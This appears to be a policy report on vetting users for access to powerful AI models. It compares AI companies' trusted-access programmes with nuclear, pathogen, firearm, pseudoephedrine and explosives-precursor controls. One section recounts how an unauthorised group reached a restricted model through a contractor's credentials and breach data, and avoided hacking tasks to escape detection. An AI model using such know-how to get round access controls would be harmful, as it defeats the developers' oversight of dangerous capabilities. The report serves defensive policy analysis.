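In biology, OpenAI asks much more of the applicant's employer. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, it offers organisations its mainline models for legitimate life-sciences work and directs those that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind, a separate life-sciences model. The applicant must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to the organisation and the authority to act for it. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a vaccine laboratory can justify questions about viruses more easily than a marketing firm can.

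The form also includes attestations about the organisation's own controls. These cover channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate", and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, and must correct its answers whenever they stop being true. If someone uses the access in breach of the terms and this harms a third party, the customer covers OpenAI's costs.

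These terms give an employer a financial reason to choose its users carefully, but also a reason to hesitate before reporting a breach, since the report may lead to a bill. OpenAI can ask for documents, but most of the evidence is the applicant's word, and a ticked box about access reviews does not show that anyone carries them out.

OpenAI limited an earlier scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, to select institutions that already had service agreements with it. It too involved a review of biosafety and security controls before institutions gained access to a less restricted service.

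Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and the two enrolled the first participants together, all of them US organisations. By the release of Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply. Members use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, while other restrictions stay in place. If a non-member asks Fable about research and development in the life sciences, the question is passed to an Opus model. Anthropic says it has cut the filters' false positives on elementary biology and medical questions by 85%. This helps students and patients, but working biologists still need approval.

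### Three published designs

Researchers had proposed ways to organise such access before most of these programmes took their present form. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, starts from the idea that a developer can use access to give defenders a lead over attackers, and sets out three options. Under "Promote Access", a capability is open to all, and the developer works to get defenders to use it. Under "Manage Access", users get different levels of access depending on vetting. "Deny by Default" limits the capability to a few highly trusted defenders.

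AI companies have used all three options. OpenAI's free security scanning for open-source projects resembles the first, Daybreak resembles the second, and Glasswing in April 2026 resembled the third. Anthropic moved from the third option to the second within six months, as it built safeguards and an application process. OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction with its strongest cybersecurity models.

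*Know Your Scientist* (2026) deals with AI models that design proteins and other biological molecules. It argues that filters can miss dangerous designs because nobody can reliably predict from a new sequence what the molecule will do, and a dangerous one may not resemble anything on a list. The paper therefore proposes a know-your-customer approach with three tiers. In the first, universities and other research institutions vouch for their own researchers and are responsible for vetting them. The second compares a model's outputs with known dangerous sequences. The third monitors for behaviour that does not fit the research a user declared. All three tiers apply to every user, whereas Daybreak's users move up a tier to get more access.

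The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, has published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools. Under this framework, the checks on users depend on how much harm a tool could do. Low-risk tools can stay open to anyone, so that scientists do not have to submit unnecessary applications and developers do not have to review them.

The designs and the programmes differ most on who should judge the user. A developer can see the requests if it keeps records, but it knows a stranger only through documents and a form. A university that has worked with a biologist for ten years knows whether she has a laboratory and a project that needs the model, and her colleagues may notice if she becomes erratic. But universities want their staff to have good tools, and a university that vouches for everybody bears little of the harm unless somebody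 traces the misuse back to it. Relying on institutions also excludes people who do not belong to one, whereas Daybreak Blue has a route for individuals.

A government can consult criminal and intelligence records that neither of the others can see. It also has its own interests, and Anthropic's partners abroad waited while US organisations regained access to Mythos.

There is little evidence about the results of any of the choices described so far. Face-matching software has measured error rates, but in its announcements about its cybersecurity programme between February and August 2026, OpenAI did not give an approval rate, a typical waiting time, the number of members who misused their access, or how many of the promised thousands of individuals it had admitted. On waiting times, it said only that the identity check may be quick and that the rest depends on its review. Anthropic has given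 numbers of organisations, but it invited Glasswing's first partners, so there was no approval rate to publish for them.

OpenAI has disclosed a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and invited their owners to apply again under the current rules. It did not say how many accounts were involved or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed verification.

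## Vetted insiders and the limits of background screening

AI companies have published very little about how well their vetting works, but governments have vetted people for dangerous jobs for decades, and some of what they learned is public. Much of it concerns insiders, people with authorised access who misuse it or pass it on. Many of them had passed a background check first.

### What reliability screening examines

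The US military runs a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons. Nominees have already had a security clearance investigation, which covers matters such as crime, debt, drugs and foreign contacts. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), an official then reviews the results alongside the nominee's personnel and health records, checks the nominee's qualifications and conducts an interview. Everyone selected takes drug tests, and people in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests.

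The official and others must then keep observing the person at work. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012, since reissued), certification depends on this continued evaluation as well as the first screening. Losing certification is not a punishment or a basis for discipline. This should make it easier to take someone off nuclear duties during an illness or a divorce, because nobody has to prove wrongdoing.

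Researchers who want to work with the most closely regulated germs and toxins, such as anthrax, go through a security risk assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* defines this as an electronic records check by the FBI. Each applicant submits a form and fingerprints, and FBI analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases to see whether the applicant is a "restricted person" under the USA PATRIOT Act. The Act bars, among others, people convicted of or indicted for a serious crime, unlawful drug users, and anyone a court has committed to a mental institution.

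| Subject | Nuclear weapons work | Pathogen work |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Clearance investigation | FBI database search |
| Finances | Clearance investigation | Not among the legal bars |
| Health | Health records and drug tests | Drug use or commitment to an institution, if a record exists |
| Foreign ties | Clearance investigation, plus polygraphs in some posts | Immigration and national security databases |
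| Conduct at work | Personnel records, interview, continuing observation | Left to the laboratory, for the most dangerous agents |

The pathogen check is much narrower. The FBI looks only for the listed disqualifiers, so a scientist with heavy debts and a grudge against the laboratory could pass.

Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, have also had to assess each person's suitability before and after granting access. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* leaves each institution to write its own policy. According to the program's *FAQ: Personnel Suitability Assessment*, the rules do not specifically require laboratories to keep monitoring anyone's medication or medical problems.

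### The base-rate problem

Even a fairly accurate screening test works badly when almost everyone who takes it is innocent. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. The council assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and calculated the results at two thresholds. One fails people on fairly weak signs of lying, and the other only on stronger signs.

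| Result | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the low threshold, the test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails 16% of the innocent employees. But there are 9,990 innocent employees, so only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. The agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and the test would miss the other two.

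Raising the threshold cuts the false alarms to 39, and about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy. However, eight of the ten spies pass. The test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly at this setting, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

These figures also show that passing the test can do little to lower the chance that an employee is a spy. One in 1,000 employees is a spy, compared with about one in 1,245 of those who pass at the high threshold. The low threshold reduces this to about one in 4,200, but puts 1,598 innocent people under suspicion.

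If the same test is given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83% of those who fail at the low threshold are guilty, as are 98% of those who fail at the high one. Only the base rate, the share of guilty people in the group, has changed. The National Research Council found that the base rate mattered far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold. It added that its conclusions apply to any procedure of similar accuracy, so replacing the polygraph with an interview or a questionnaire would not avoid the problem.

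The council thought its example overstated the polygraph's accuracy in screening. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about a particular act. Screening questions are vaguer, and spies may train themselves to beat the test.

Nobody knows what share of applicants to AI access programmes have bad intentions. It could be higher than among government employees, because criminals have a reason to seek out a model that will write attack code. Suppose one applicant in 100 has bad intentions and the developer's screening is as accurate as the council's test at the low threshold. Of 10,000 applicants, the developer would correctly refuse 80, wrongly refuse about 1,580 and admit 20 who meant harm. It might accept the wrong refusals, because being denied access to a model is usually less serious than losing a career,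 but it would still have to plan for misuse by the 20 it admitted.

Doctors often follow an unreliable screening test with a more accurate one for everyone who tests positive. The council knew of no more accurate test to follow the polygraph, and advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate. It thought that polygraphs could still deter some spies and prompt some confessions. Polygraphs have these effects only if people believe they work, and managers who also believe this may relax their other precautions.

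### The Ivins case

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to US senators and news organisations. Twenty-two people became infected and five died. After a seven-year investigation led by the FBI, the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone in sending the envelopes. Ivins was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where he was authorised to work with anthrax.

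Investigators had first focused on Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same laboratory. He once had access to the right strain of anthrax, appeared to know how to spread it by post, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. All of this had an innocent explanation, since biodefence specialists often devised such scenarios for training and Hatfill was being treated for a persistent infection. The FBI traced the spores to a flask and eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms where it was kept. Investigators scrutinised more than 1,000 people as possible suspects, and in a group that large some innocent people are bound to look suspicious.

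Ivins had created the flask, known as RMR-1029, and looked after it. The department says it ruled out everyone else with access. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the case against him.

The scientific part of that case is weaker than the department suggested. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from RMR-1029 but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently in another batch, a possibility investigators had not rigorously examined. The committee also could not estimate how much skill the sender needed. It reviewed only the scientific evidence and took no view on whether Ivins was guilty.

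A separate panel of psychiatrists and other experts read Ivins's sealed medical records under a court order. They found that he already had a long history of mental illness when the laboratory hired him in 1980, as CBS News' *Panel: Anthrax vetting should have been tougher* reported. He had left this history off his medical forms, but he had named a psychiatrist he had seen on his disclosure forms. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. According to the panel, he would have lost his clearance, and with it his access to anthrax, if they had read those records.

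Gustavson, in *NTI Seminar*, reports other leads described by Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist who served on the panel. Ivins had put question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder on his clearance forms, and nobody asked him why. His therapists had sent letters, but nobody read them because they were long and hard to decipher.

The panel knew before it opened the files that the FBI blamed Ivins, and its chairman had advised the FBI during the investigation. A troubling psychiatric history looks more like a warning when the person is already suspected of five killings. But the finding about the vetting holds even if Ivins was innocent, because the investigators who vetted him had the name of someone to call and did not call.

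Today's background check for access to pathogens might not have found the problem either. According to *Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013), the panel learned that Ivins had committed burglaries for years without being caught and had told only his psychiatrists. A search of criminal databases would not have found the burglaries.

An employer could instead demand to read every scientist's psychiatric notes, and the panel recommended making consent to this a condition of clearance. Ivins had given his consent repeatedly, but the Army never used it. If patients know their employer may read the notes, however, some will tell their psychiatrists less or avoid treatment. Many people with a psychiatric history who were never dangerous would also lose their jobs.

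Within about a year of Ivins's death, two expert panels rejected extending nuclear-style monitoring to biologists in general. They feared it would drive away talented researchers, cost too much and flag innocent people. Culp replies that there is hardly any evidence that researchers would leave, and that the Army and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory already test their microbiologists in some of these ways. He would accept some false suspicion where a single person could cause mass casualties. The two sides differ mainly over how many innocent people it is worth burdening to stop one attacker. The base-rate calculation provides numbers for that argument but cannot settle it.

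### How organisations miss insiders

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected security failures at nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. They chose instructive disasters, so their cases can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, but they show how screening that looked sound on paper failed.

Some people change after they pass a background check. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Honest people can also act under threat. In Northern Ireland in 2004, robbers took the families of two bank managers hostage and made the managers help them steal £26 million. No background check could have predicted the managers' involvement, because they had done nothing wrong.

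Loyalty does little to prevent bad judgement. Bunn and Sagan think that Ivins, if he sent the anthrax letters, probably did not intend to kill anybody and wanted to revive interest in his anthrax work. Investigators looking for sympathy with terrorists would have found none. In a milder case, John Deutch handled highly sensitive information on an insecure computer connected to the internet while he was director of the CIA. A trusted researcher who shares a model login to save a colleague some paperwork makes the same kind of mistake.

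Insiders can also study the system that is supposed to catch them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided job moves that would have required a polygraph.

Organisations sometimes have evidence that an insider is dangerous but file it where nobody will use it. Before the US Army major Nidal Hasan shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, he had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors for years. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and he was about to transfer to another base, which would then be responsible for him. His formal evaluations stayed positive. When an FBI-led task force looked into his emails to a known extremist, it relied on those evaluations and took the matter no further. An AI developer that asks an employer to vouch for its staff could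 end up relying on similar evaluations.

False alarms can also make people less willing to check real ones. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a US site that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. A screening programme that flags 200 innocent people for every real threat could easily tire its reviewers in the same way.

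### Security professionals who became attackers

AI companies' cybersecurity programmes favour people who defend computer systems for a living. In 2023, three such people attacked companies with ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay.

Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, helping companies recover from attacks. Angelo Martino and Kevin Martin worked for DigitalMint, negotiating with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims (The Hacker News, 2026). The three men used ransomware from a group called BlackCat, which took 20% of any payment. Security Affairs' *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling* lists five targets, including a doctor's office and a drone manufacturer, and demands from $300,000 to about $10 million. Only a medical device company paid, sending roughly $1.2 million in Bitcoin.

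Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to commit extortion, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. The following spring, a judge sentenced each of them to four years in prison.

Martino had also sold BlackCat confidential information about how five of his own clients planned to negotiate, so that it could demand as much as they would pay. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that investigators seized $10 million in assets from him. DigitalMint denied any wrongdoing by the company, dismissed both employees and cooperated with investigators.

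These attacks came before the permissive cybersecurity models, and the Justice Department did not mention AI in its announcements. But all three men would have been strong applicants to a trusted-access programme, because they had real names, relevant jobs and a convincing need for the tools. A background search would have found nothing unless one of them had an earlier criminal record, and the department mentions none.

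Three criminals among incident responders do not show that the profession is dishonest. Nobody can calculate a rate from the case without knowing how many people do this work and how many others have committed such crimes undetected. The case does show a difficulty with checking applicants' skills, though, because an expert who wants to cause damage will be better at it.

### The Claude Mythos Preview incident

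On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited the model to organisations chosen for Project Glasswing because of the model's hacking ability.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm in that statement how the group got in, who was involved or what they did with the model.

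Bloomberg attributed those details to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to this source, the group belonged to a private online forum and gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials, together with details from a data breach at the AI training company Mercor, to work out where the model was. The source said the group had used Mythos regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

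Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use Mythos but weaker evidence for the other claims, especially that nobody had used the model for hacking. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to keep Anthropic from noticing it, so its restraint may not show what it would have done with less risk of discovery.

If the source is right, someone at a contractor that needed access to test the model shared that access, so the failure happened outside the list of organisations Anthropic had chosen. Vetting Apple or JPMorganChase does not screen testers at another company. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) described the incident as a security failure by the vendor as much as a failure to govern the model.

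David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across the chosen organisations probably had access and said that a leak "was bound to happen". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, also reports his view that China must already have got in. His only stated reason was that a random online forum had managed it.

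### What helps beyond screening

One response is to keep evaluating people after admitting them, as the nuclear programme does. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, which found that 92% of cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. An initial background check cannot detect a setback that happens later. But the study covered only saboteurs, and most people who have such setbacks sabotage nothing, so a setback is a reason to pay attention but poor grounds for an accusation. Continued checks can also fail. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while spying for Moscow inside the CIA.

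Employers can also try to remove the grievance. Bunn and Sagan recommend recognizing good work, dealing with bullying managers and setting up complaint procedures that lead to action. These measures are cheap and worth taking for other reasons, though Bunn and Sagan acknowledge that nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the risk of the most serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material.

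Another approach is least privilege, or giving people only the access their work requires. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ: Security Risk Assessment* applies it to visitors. Anyone who could get hold of a dangerous pathogen needs full approval, while someone whose duties never allow this can enter with an approved escort. Cutting the number of people with access reduces both the threats and the false alarms. If the council had 1,000 employees instead of 10,000 and spies were equally common, there would be one spy instead of ten, and the low threshold would flag about 160 innocent people instead of 1,598.

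Narrow access also makes an investigation easier, as it did when the FBI cleared Hatfill. But it does little to stop people who abuse access they need for their work. Ivins's job was to look after the flask, and a contractor that evaluates a model must be able to use it. A developer could still limit the contractor to particular machines or a set two-week period, which would make a borrowed login less useful.

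A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together. Culp quotes the microbiologist Richard Ebright, who wanted one for work with the most dangerous pathogens, along with video monitoring and psychological assessments. The best evidence for the rule is indirect. In one database of insider crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% involved several insiders conspiring. Most insiders therefore seem to have acted without an inside partner, and requiring a second person might have stopped some of them. Others would have looked for an accomplice. Two bodyguards of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi conspired to assassinate her in 1984, and two of the three ransomware attackers were colleagues. The robbers of the Northern Ireland bank got past its two-person rule for the vault by coercing both managers.

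OpenAI's Daybreak has a mild version of the rule, in which an administrator approves the employee but not each request. Requiring a second expert to approve every request would be slow, but a developer could require this only for the few most dangerous uses, such as running an attack against a live system.

Finally, colleagues can report what they notice. In the sabotage study, 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand, and their organisations ignored the signs. This suggests that colleagues often have useful information, although the study did not count employees who worried their colleagues but never did any harm. Requiring people to report is not enough. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged links to al-Qaeda, worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He told fellow union members, "We are brothers in the union, but if a holy war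 comes, look out." Workers had to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none reported this.

People may keep quiet about a colleague because they like them, dread the paperwork or fear ruining a career over a bad joke. The two panels that rejected nuclear-style monitoring for biologists hoped that a supportive workplace would overcome this reluctance and that troubled researchers would give up their access voluntarily and without stigma. Culp points out that the panels had little evidence for this approach. Evidence on insider threats is thin in general. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, reports progress on some types of threat but significant gaps in others.

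Peer reporting also works only for people who have colleagues. A hospital's security team might notice that one of its members has become angry and secretive, but an independent researcher who gets Daybreak Blue access and works alone at home may have no colleagues to notice such a change.

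## Straw purchases and smurfing of restricted goods

Background screening covers only the person who applies. Someone who expects to fail can use a straw purchaser, an eligible person who buys the restricted good for them. A buyer who wants more than the permitted amount can split the acquisition among many people or transactions so that each stays under a per-person limit, which is called smurfing. In both cases, the goods can reach the wrong person even if the seller carries out every required check correctly.

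Governments have spent decades trying to prevent straw purchases and smurfing of guns, cold medicine and bomb-making chemicals, and they have measured some of the results.

### Firearms

US federal law bars some people, including convicted felons, from having guns. A licensed dealer must therefore inspect a buyer's photo identification, record the buyer's details and generally run the buyer through a national background check system. These steps check only the person at the counter, so the dealer has to ask whether the gun is for someone else.

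Gun buyers must state on Form 4473, issued by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), whether they are the "actual transferee/buyer". Someone acquiring a gun on another person's behalf is not, although genuine gifts are allowed. ATF warns on the form that a false "yes" is a felony. ATF (2023) added a question about whether the buyer intends to pass the gun to someone who cannot legally own one or who would use it in a serious crime.

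A person willing to buy a gun for a felon will probably also declare falsely that they are buying it for themselves, and the dealer can seldom tell. The declaration matters mostly afterwards, because prosecutors can charge the buyer with lying on it.

The US Supreme Court's *Abramski v. United States* (2014) concerned one of these lies. Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock pistol for his uncle because he thought his old police card would get him a discount. The uncle sent him a $400 cheque marked "Glock 19 handgun". Abramski declared that he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and gave his uncle the gun. The uncle could legally have bought it himself, so Abramski argued that the lie made no difference. He also argued more broadly that the law applied only to the person at the counter, whoever ended up with the gun.

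The court rejected both arguments five to four, with Justice Scalia writing the dissent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Abramski v. United States*. The majority accepted that the statute does not mention straw purchasers, but said that on Abramski's reading the background check "would be of the wrong person" and any criminal could avoid it by hiring someone to buy the gun. Police who traced a gun from a crime scene would find only the intermediary, who might know almost nothing about the real buyer. In one earlier case, a straw purchaser bought military-style rifles for a man he knew only by a nickname.

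Abramski got five years' probation. Federal agents had learned of the purchase by luck, when they searched his home over a different crime and found a receipt from his uncle.

Congress made straw purchasing a separate offence in 2022. Prosecutors had previously relied on laws against false statements, with maximum sentences of five or ten years, and some critics dismissed these cases as paperwork violations. The new offence, in the United States Code's *Straw purchasing of firearms* (2023), carries up to 15 years, or up to 25 if the buyer knew or had reason to believe that someone would use the gun in a serious crime. It applies only when the buyer knows or has reason to believe that the recipient is barred from having guns, plans a serious crime, or plans to pass the gun to such a person. Abramski's purchase for his uncle would apparently fall outside it, though his false answer would still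 be a crime.

The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2024) counted 250 people charged with gun trafficking under the new law, 80 of them under the straw-purchase provision. It also explains that these cases are hard to find because a straw purchase looks like any other sale until the gun turns up with someone who should not have it.

Straw purchasers are nevertheless common in the cases investigators do find. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used* covers 9,708 trafficking investigations from 2017 to 2021. Agents worked out how the guns reached the illegal market in 8,373 of them, and 39.5% of those involved a straw purchaser or a ring of them. The share rose from 38.1% in 2017 to 42.6% in 2021. Only unlicensed dealing was more common, at 40.7%, and some cases involved both. Licensed dealers trafficked guns in fewer than 2% of cases, so straw purchasers seem mostly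 to buy from dealers who are not complicit.

These are shares of investigations, and shares of trafficked guns or gun crimes could be quite different. For example, ATF has no direct jurisdiction over thefts from private owners, so its cases probably under-represent stolen guns.

Guns last for years and carry serial numbers, which helps investigators. Police can trace a gun to its first buyer, and several traced guns from the same buyer suggest that the buyer is reselling them. According to ATF, almost a third of trafficking investigations in 2021 began with referrals from crime-gun intelligence centres, and almost 18% began with a review of tracing data.

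The government is considering looser rules. ATF's *Revising Firearms Transaction Record, "Form 4473"* (2026) proposes accepting digital identity documents, allowing leases and utility bills as proof of address, and keeping a completed form and its background check valid for 60 days instead of 30. American Rifleman's *ATF Proposes Changes to Form 4473* describes a related proposal that would let dealers ship guns to the homes of buyers in the same state after a verification process. Everytown for Gun Safety (2026), which campaigns for gun control, objected that the changes to the form and the rules would make straw purchasers harder to prosecute.

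### Pseudoephedrine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines, and illegal laboratories use it to make methamphetamine. Because they need many packs, the US government limits how much each person can buy.

In 2004, Oklahoma became the first state to make customers buying pseudoephedrine show photo identification and pharmacists log each sale. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 limits each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, and requires shops to keep the medicine behind the counter or locked up.

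At first the limits seemed to work. *Drug Control* (2013), by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that police recorded more than 24,000 "lab incidents" in 2004, a figure that includes dumpsites and seized equipment as well as working laboratories. The number had fallen to about 7,000 by 2007, but it was back above 15,000 by 2010. Officials blamed smurfing and a new way of making small batches, which needed less pseudoephedrine and let addicts supply themselves.

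The federal law allowed shops to keep paper logbooks, so someone could buy the limit at several pharmacies before anyone compared the logbooks. States responded with electronic systems that share sales records between shops. The largest, the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), covered 17 states by the end of 2012, and the medicine's manufacturers paid for it. When a customer has reached the limit in any of those states, the clerk gets an alert to stop the sale. In 2011, when 11 states took part, the system logged about 15.5 million purchases and blocked about 435,000 more, or roughly one attempt in 37.

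NPLEx prevents one person from buying too much under one name, but organisers can recruit more people. GAO reports that they have enlisted students, homeless people, elderly people and gang members. A box that costs $7 or less can sell for $30 to $100, which leaves organisers plenty of money to pay their recruits. Some groups were relatives and friends buying for one user's laboratory. Others sold to brokers, who often supplied large laboratories that Mexican trafficking organisations ran in California.

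False identities have the same effect as extra people. In 2012, police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identity documents to buy more than 664 grams over nine months. The tracking system blocked one purchase, of 2.4 grams. Eight people buying the limit of 9 grams a month in their own names would have collected almost as much, 648 grams, so the false documents may have helped mainly by keeping any one name from reaching the limit month after month.

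Police in Tennessee and Indiana also complained that NPLEx makes suspects harder to notice, because it blocks sales over the limit and so prevents the offence. Their older systems recorded these sales without stopping them, and officers could use the resulting offence to get a search warrant. False names also made the records less reliable as evidence, and some prosecutors wanted eyewitnesses or surveillance before filing charges.

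Lab incidents rose in the three states that had tracked sales electronically for longest:

| State | Tracking began | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |

Incidents might have risen further without tracking, since the small-batch method was also spreading. But tracking did not keep incidents at their 2007 level. The Tennessee Comptroller's *Comptroller Releases Report on Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (2013) found that small laboratories were still producing the drug despite the tracking laws. *Smurfing in Small Toxic Meth Labs* drew on interviews with 77 policymakers and police in five states, so it is better evidence of how officials saw these laws than of their effects.

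Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and made pseudoephedrine available only by prescription. The rule set no fixed limit on the amount, but every recruit had to persuade a doctor, sometimes just by telephone, that they needed the medicine. Mississippi's lab incidents fell by 66% from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. Oregon's had already fallen by almost 63% in 2005, the year before its rule began, and kept falling. In GAO's statistical model, which adjusted for factors such as police presence and distance from Mexico, Oregon's rule was associated with a drop of more than 90% in the rate of lab incidents.

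There are good reasons to doubt that the rule caused the whole fall in incidents. Incidents also fell by between 76% and 94% in the states around Oregon, none of which required prescriptions, and by more than half in most of Mississippi's neighbours. Federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of 2011, so police had one less reason to report them. Two studies from 2012, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Strauberg and Sharma, did not find the fall in Oregon that GAO found. GAO attributed the disagreement to differences in the models and in when each team extracted the data.

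In Missouri, incidents rose by nearly 7% statewide from 2010 to 2011 but fell by almost half in the south-east, where most communities had adopted prescription rules. Cooks' purchases in other states also suggest that the rule made supplies harder to get. Whenever police in Oregon could trace the pseudoephedrine at a laboratory, it had come from a neighbouring state. People with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases in nearby states that used NPLEx, though some of these were presumably for colds. Police in Oregon and Mississippi knew of no laboratory supplied through forged prescriptions or by visiting several doctors, so driving across the border was apparently easier than either. Arkansas and Alabama then changed their laws to stop most of these visitors from buying without a prescription.

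The restriction also burdened people with colds. Sales of pseudoephedrine in Mississippi, excluding Walmart's, fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the lost sales must have been to smurfs, but nobody knows how many were to people who went without the medicine or switched to another.

None of these rules could do much about imports. The Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that Mexican organisations already made about 80% of the methamphetamine Americans consumed. The Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine* notes that the 2005 law also limited imports of the raw chemicals and required the government to work with Mexico against smuggling. Even so, traffickers kept Oregon well supplied with the finished drug after the state's laboratories almost disappeared. Oregon did avoid explosions, poisoned houses and children growing up beside toxic waste, but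 the rule failed if its aim was to make methamphetamine scarce.

### Explosives precursors

Explosives precursors are ordinary chemicals that can also be used to make homemade bombs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bans the public from buying or possessing certain precursors above set concentrations. The EU had restricted these chemicals since 2013, but according to the new regulation, the earlier rules had not adequately kept criminals from getting them.

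Member states can license private individuals to buy some of these substances. The licensing authority has to consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and any criminal convictions anywhere in the European Union. A licence lasts up to three years. At each sale, the seller checks the customer's identity and licence and writes the amount sold on the licence.

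The licence therefore works as a shared record of purchases that the customer carries from shop to shop. It also makes smurfing harder, because each recruit must get a licence and convince an official that they personally need the goods, whereas an American smurf needed only an identity card.

Professional users such as farmers do not need a licence. They show identification, give their company's details and say what they want the chemical for, and the seller judges whether the use fits their trade. The seller can rely on the same check for a year unless the customer's purchases change significantly. Each seller keeps its own record of these details for 18 months, so someone posing as a farmer who bought a plausible amount from each of several suppliers might not look suspicious to any of them.

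Sellers and online marketplaces must also watch for suspicious transactions. The regulation lists warning signs, including customers who cannot plausibly explain what the product is for, want unusual quantities, refuse to show identification or insist on paying large sums in cash. Sellers may refuse a suspicious sale, but they must report it either way within 24 hours to a national contact point that is open day and night. The authorities therefore learn about customers whom a shop turns away, which avoids the problem that Tennessee's police had with NPLEx. Sellers and users must also report significant thefts and disappearances within 24 hours.

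Evidence of the regulation's effect is thin. A European Commission report cites Europol's 2022 finding that homemade explosives were still the preferred weapon of jihadist terrorists, but that finding described 2021, when the new rules had only just begun to apply. It also does not show how often the rules stopped someone from making a bomb. In July 2024 the Commission announced a revision to fix shortcomings its own evaluation had found, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*. In the consultation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the Commission asked, among other things, whether the regulation was achieving its aims.

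### The arithmetic of adding buyers

Suppose an organiser needs a quantity Q of something and each buyer may have at most q. The organiser then needs Q/q buyers, rounded up to a whole number. If police catch each buyer independently with probability p, the chance that every buyer escapes is (1 − p) multiplied by itself once per buyer. The chance that police catch at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^(Q/q)

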